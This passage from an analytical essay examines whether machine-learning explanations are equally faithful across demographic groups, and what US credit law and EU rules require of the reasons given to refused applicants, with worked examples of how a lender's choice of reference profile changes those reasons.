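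Popoola and Sheppard write that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, and credit this to a 2020 paper by Tom Begley and colleagues. Dai and colleagues describe that paper as presenting a way to use SHAP to explain a model's unfairness. The measurements in this section support the weaker claim that some groups get worse explanations and that these groups are sometimes minorities.

### Gaps in explanations of text and in written explanations

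Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the question to text, testing six attribution methods on five language models. Two of their data sets use pairs of sentences that are identical except for words such as "he" and "she", so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. Every method showed significant gender differences in at least some settings, including differences in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These persisted when the models were trained only on unbiased data, and the researchers conclude that the differences come mainly from the explanation methods.

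That conclusion is doubtful, because balanced data don't guarantee that a model treats both genders the same way. In one of the tasks, where the model has to identify the gender in a sentence, it could look for "she" and "her" and answer "male" whenever it finds neither. Removing "he" from a male sentence then wouldn't change its output. Because of the model and the measure, even a perfectly faithful explanation would have a comprehensiveness of about zero for male sentences and a high one for female sentences.

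A further gap can arise when a language model turns attribution scores into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain SHAP scores to people with unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education. Some of the texts contained plausible but false statements. Certain feature values triggered these errors, so the errors were more common in groups where those values were more common. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

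The texts also differed between groups in tone and in how much they explained, mostly when the prompt mentioned the person's protected attribute. Withholding the attribute removed most of these differences but did not fix the false statements. In this study, a text is faithful if it agrees with the SHAP scores, so a text could count as faithful and still repeat a misleading score.

### Proposed axioms for fair explanations

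Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition. Let $E(X)$ be the explanation for a person with features $X$, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the features relevant to the task and $A$ the protected attribute. Explanations are fair if, for all groups $a$ and $b$ and all values $x$ of the relevant features,

$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b).$$

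The definition requires that people with the same relevant features get the same range of explanations, whatever their group. Five axioms are derived from this definition and earlier measures.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations |
| Counterfactual stability | A person's explanation stays the same if only their group changes |
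| Distributional parity | Explanations follow the same distribution in every group |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on an explanation to reverse a refusal costs each group about the same |
| Epistemic accessibility | Members of every group are equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations |

They say that existing measures can approximate all of these except epistemic accessibility, which requires studies of people.

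The listed axioms do not explicitly require faithfulness. A program that returned the same highlights for everyone would satisfy process consistency, counterfactual stability and distributional parity perfectly. A faithful explanation can also violate the axioms. If a lender's model subtracts 2 from the logit of everyone in one group, a faithful explanation has to change when the applicant's group changes. That change violates counterfactual stability, but the fault is in the model, and an explanation that satisfied the axiom would hide that fault.

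Distributional parity can fail even when the model has no such fault. If one group has lower incomes on average, a model that weights income the same for everyone will give that group lower scores for income. The general definition compares only people with the same relevant features, which avoids this problem, but the axiom omits that condition.

A similar problem affects another of Popoola and Sheppard's measures, from *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), which compares integrated-gradients scores calculated from different groups' average inputs. For a linear model, this means multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between the groups' averages, squaring the results and adding them up. The measure is therefore above zero whenever the groups' averages differ on a feature the model uses. Differences in error rates accounted for only 6 per cent of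 the variation in this measure. That is good evidence that the two are distinct, but not that models with equal error rates often reach their predictions differently for different groups.

Other measures compare stability between groups. *GESD* (2026) averages a person's SHAP and LIME scores, adds noise to the input and checks whether the explanations change more for one group. *MESD* (2026) extends this to combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, and corrects for small samples. A method that gave everyone identical highlights would again get a perfect result, so equal stability doesn't show that explanations are equally faithful.

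### Remedies and their costs

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by changing how they fitted the explanation model. For decision trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not consistently reduce the gaps, and it made the gap substantially larger for the intensive-care logistic regression. Balancing should help mainly when a group is too small to influence the fit, but sample size rarely seems to cause the gaps.

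LIME needs another approach because its artificial inputs don't belong to any group. The researchers fitted LIME's linear model once, found the artificial inputs it got wrong, and refitted it with more weight on those. This reduced the gaps for three of the four neural networks, but not for the one trained on reoffending data. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Neither method significantly lowered overall fidelity.

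Changing the classifier had larger effects and larger drawbacks. Training the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally reduced the decision tree's mean gap in accuracy from 7.4 points to 0.8. Part of that reduction came from a difference in training data. Only the original network was trained on equal numbers of passes and failures, and an ordinary network trained without that balancing had a gap of 3.9 points. Pushing the network close to equal pass rates across groups also made it predict a pass for more than 99 per cent of students. An explanation of such a model is faithful for every group because the model makes the same prediction for almost everyone.

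Removing features that carry information about the protected attribute had a similar drawback. On the intensive-care data, the gaps in accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the classifier now predicted death for only about 3 per cent of patients. An AUROC gap of up to 6.6 points also remained.

Plausibility can also differ between groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that a training penalty narrowed group differences in how well explanations matched human annotations, but moderately reduced F1. This improvement in plausibility is not evidence that the explanations became more equally faithful across groups.

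### Whether faithfulness should be equal

The easiest way to remove a gap is to make explanations worse for the better-served group. The lender could choose an explanation model with 75 per cent fidelity for both groups, but that would help nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest maximising fidelity for the worst-served group instead. By that rule, the lender should prefer a model with fidelity of 90 per cent for the majority and 85 per cent for the minority over the original, which had 95 and 75. The new model would be right about 10 more minority applicants but 45 fewer majority applicants, and overall fidelity would fall from 93 to 89.5 per cent. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a wrong explanation harms each person.

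The lender may not have to make this exchange. Suppose its classifier classifies most majority applicants by income alone but minority applicants by a combination of income, debt and length of employment. A one-feature explanation will be less faithful for the minority however carefully someone fits it. The lender could give those applicants a longer explanation, which would be more faithful but harder to read. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that forcing explanations to have the same number of features for each group could reduce fidelity if the model uses more information about one group. The difference in complexity is also worth investigating because it may mean that the classifier applies different rules to the two groups.

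A fidelity gap doesn't measure whether the classifier itself is fair. The intensive-care logistic regression predicted death at rates only 1.4 points apart for men and women, yet the tree that summarised it had an AUROC gap of 8.1. Conversely, if a lender's model discriminates completely, approving everyone in one group and refusing everyone in the other, an explanation that names the group is perfectly faithful for both, so the fidelity gap is zero.

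An auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for each group, using more than one score and stating the group's size. The auditor should also test the classifier's outputs directly, especially for groups with low fidelity, where there is less reason to rely on reassuring explanations.

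## How explanations are chosen in practice, and what the law asks of them

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get conflicting results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

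The participants looked at the top five to ten features, the order of those features, and whether each counted for or against the output. Differences in the scores themselves did not bother them, and all but one thought that scores from different methods aren't comparable. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. This participant was judging plausibility. If the model really treats bankruptcy as a point in the applicant's favour, the lender needs to see the implausible explanation.

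### How often methods conflict, and how people choose

Krishna and colleagues turned the participants' criteria into measures, such as the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common (feature agreement) and the share that also have the same position in both (rank agreement). They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, input times gradient and integrated gradients.

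The conflicts were often severe. For a network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would score about 0.02. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on individual pixels was 0.001.

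Some of the higher figures mean little. The COMPAS data had only seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Some of the conflict also arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second contribution, so both rankings can be right, as with the two investments. A data scientist can resolve this kind of conflict by deciding which of the two they need to know.

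In an online survey, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. In 86 per cent of responses, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. The sample was small and half of it came from universities, so the percentages may not hold across industry.

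Developers could also train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets developers control the amount of disagreement. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't establish faithfulness. For the earlier function $4x - 4x^2$, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the same misleading score of zero.

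### What American lenders must tell refused applicants

A lender that simply picks its favourite explanation method may break the law. Shanklin and colleagues describe the American rules. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a creditor that refuses an application to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The same duty covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit and refusals to increase it. Regulation B sets out the details, and lenders call the letter that gives the reasons an adverse action notice.

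The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The interpretation effectively requires faithfulness, though it doesn't use the term. A notice that gives a short credit history as a reason is unlawful if the model never used credit history, even when the reason sounds plausible.

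The law's purposes also depend on faithful reasons. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, but this can't work if a lender that refused someone because of race can write "insufficient income". Notices should also help applicants correct errors in their records or improve their chances next time, and a false reason would lead them to fix the wrong thing.

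However, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't require any particular method of choosing the reasons. The official interpretation gives two example methods, which pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of people at or slightly above the passing score or the average of all applicants. For a linear model with independent features, the second method ranks factors in the same order as SHAP. A factor that counts heavily against nearly everyone will therefore seldom appear among the principal reasons, as in the forum example.

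The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) covers notices for decisions made with complex algorithms. The second (CFPB, 2023) covers whether lenders may use the checklist on the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately identify the real ones. Shanklin and colleagues cite both as confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex models.

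Neither circular is in force today. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with many other guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025). As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this did not change the Act, the regulation or the official interpretation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed only the bureau's explicit statement that a complicated model does not excuse them from doing so.

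A final rule in April 2026 made a bigger change for fairness by removing the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Notices mainly deter that direct discrimination, so they are a poor substitute for the effects test. If a lender's model decides by district, a notice that gives the district as the reason is accurate, but it doesn't show how approval rates differ between black and white applicants.

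### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick principal reasons for decisions by complex models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use this method as a case study, partly because other tools for writing notices come with less detail about how they work.

The procedure first groups related features into factors that a lender can name in a letter, such as "credit history" for several measures of past borrowing. It then compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. The score $s$ is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score among the factors. Adding a factor means switching it from its reference value to the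 applicant's value. The $k$ factors with the largest contributions become the principal reasons.

Choosing those factors is the same as choosing the notice whose factors have the highest mean contribution. Shanklin and colleagues use their general framework to show what this ranking rewards. Let $N$ be the set of $k$ factors in a notice, and let $x^{\setminus D}$ be the application after the factors in a group $D$ have taken the reference profile's values. The ranking of notices is then identical to ranking them by

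$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right).$$

A notice does well if the score falls most when the replaced group contains many of the factors the notice names. The groups are drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on their size. With four factors, for example, each group of one or three factors is twice as likely as each group of two. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the law's text and purposes justify the reference profile and the weighting of the groups.

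They conclude that the law supports a reference profile close to the standard for approval. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. One of the two official examples also uses people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants, so the law does not require a reference close to the standard. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

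The weighting of the groups determines how B-Shap treats factors that interact, and the law doesn't specify how they should be treated. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect evenly, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

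Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the cutoff and the figure for credit use is a clerical error. Correcting it would lower the score by 4, and the application would be approved. Changing either factor in the notice would not be enough, yet the notice gives the applicant no reason to check credit use. The split avoids counting the joint effect twice, but it identifies principal reasons only if "principal" means having the largest share of responsibility for the difference in scores, and the regulation doesn't define the word that way.

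Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one has no effect, so neither is counted as important, as with "awful" and "dreadful" in the film review. A lender could report how factors combined, for instance by saying that a short history counted against the applicant because credit use was also high. That would be more accurate than any division of the effect between them, though harder to fit on a form.

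### How the reference applicant changes the reasons

Even the advice to choose a reference near the cutoff leaves a lender considerable freedom. Consider a model that calculates the log-odds of default as

$$s = -2 + 0.03\,(\text{credit use}) + 0.6\,(\text{missed payments}) - 0.1\,(\text{years of history}) - 0.02\,(\text{income}),$$

where credit use is the percentage of the applicant's credit limit and income is in thousands of dollars. The lender refuses anyone with a score above −1.8. The table compares a refused applicant with three people whom the model approves.

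| | Refused applicant | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use (%) | 70 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Years of credit history | 3 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Income ($ thousands) | 40 | 45 | 90 | 120 |
| Score | 0.2 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −6.0 |

Because the model is linear, each factor's B-Shap contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant and the reference.

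| Contribution to the difference | Compared with Anna | Compared with Ben | Compared with Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Years of credit history | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Income | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

A notice with two reasons lists missed payments and credit use if the reference is Anna, but credit history and income if it is Ben or Clara. All three sets of scores are exact, and no factor interacts with another. The difference matters to the applicant. Matching Anna on missed payments and credit use would bring the applicant's score to −1.9, enough for approval. Matching Ben on credit history and income would take 12 more years of credit history and more than double the income.

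Shanklin and colleagues' argument counts against using Clara, who is far above the standard for approval, but it doesn't settle the choice between Anna and Ben, who both only just qualify. Using their average, as in the official example about people slightly above the passing score, produces yet another notice, which names credit history (0.7) and missed payments (0.6). Even choosing whichever reference is closest to the applicant requires someone to decide how many years of credit history count as the same distance as one missed payment.

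The reference can also hide discrimination. Suppose the model adds 2 to the score of every woman, and the lender compares each refused woman with an approved woman. Both are women, so sex contributes zero and will never appear in a notice. If the reference were a man, sex would contribute 2 and probably be one of the principal reasons. Similarly, a proxy such as district contributes nothing whenever the reference lives in the same district as the applicant.

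### The European rules

European law focuses on whether people can understand a decision and challenge it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right covers decisions that a company or public body makes using the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

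It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Going by the text alone, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice it may have little effect yet, for two reasons. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system has that status until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the main rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts the lenders that use them from Article 86 as well. A bank could then keep an existing scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation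 under the Act. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

People refused credit already have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

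The credit scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but doesn't have to publish its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary. A summary on the Swiss site datenrecht.ch adds that neither a bare formula nor a step-by-step account of the calculation is enough. The person being scored has to learn which of their personal data the company used and how.

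Neither Article 86 nor the ruling requires an input-based explanation or a test of faithfulness. Telling someone which data counted and how comes close to an input-based explanation, but a company could do this in words, without attribution scores. Accuracy still matters, because nobody can effectively challenge a decision if they have been given a false account of it, and the official headings of the judgment include verifying the accuracy of the information provided. The American rules are more explicit and require lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually scored. A European company that gives a clear but unfaithful explanation has probably failed in its duty, though the refused applicant would find that hard to prove.

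### Choosing the most comfortable explanation

A company that is free to choose its own explanation method can try several and keep the one that causes it the least trouble. Shanklin and colleagues cite research by Sebastian Bordt and others on how the ambiguity of such explanations lets providers choose ones that are hard to contest. The lender in the example has a motive to compare applicants with Ben, because an applicant might find a mistake to dispute in a record of missed payments, but few people can dispute the length of their credit history.

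The lender can also change which factor comes first by grouping features differently. With Anna as the reference, missed payments contribute 1.2 and come first. If the lender splits these into missed card payments and missed loan payments, and the applicant has one of each, each contributes 0.6 and credit use comes first with 0.9.

Suppose a lender wants to keep a postcode out of its notices, and each reasonable combination of method, reference and grouping omits it for one applicant in five. If the combinations were independent, a lender that tried 12 of them on each application would find at least one that omits the postcode 93 per cent of the time, since $1 - 0.8^{12} = 0.93$. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The lender wouldn't have to falsify anything, because it could defend each combination on its own.

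Lenders would lose most of this freedom if they had to use one procedure for everyone and fix it before seeing the results. For that commitment to be credible, they would have to disclose the reference profile, the grouping, the treatment of interactions and the number of reasons. Saying that a notice "uses Shapley values" isn't enough, as Anna and Ben show. Disclosure would also help applicants understand a notice, because a comparison with people who only just qualified calls for a different response than a comparison with the lender's best customers.

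However, disclosure wouldn't reveal whether the lender followed its own procedure or whether the procedure works well on its model. Refused applicants can't check this, because each has only one notice and no access to the model. An outside examiner with access could take a sample of refused applications, replace factors one or two at a time with values from people who only just qualified, and rerun the model. If factors missing from the notices often changed the decision when the named ones did not, the lender would have to justify its choice of reasons. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, this test would have exposed the importance of credit use. The examiner would need the exact version of the model that made the decisions, since retraining can change the order of the features. The test should also compare real applicants, in case the model behaves differently on the altered applications.

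Companies may object that such tests would expose trade secrets. According to CDBF, the Court held in the Austrian case that secrecy doesn't prevent a company from giving the information to an authority or court, which must then weigh the competing interests. This makes independent checking possible in Europe, but only after someone has begun a dispute.

Checking for discrimination also requires knowing which groups applicants belong to, and lenders often don't have this information. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For a bank that uses a credit-scoring system, the new provision is only a permission and explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.
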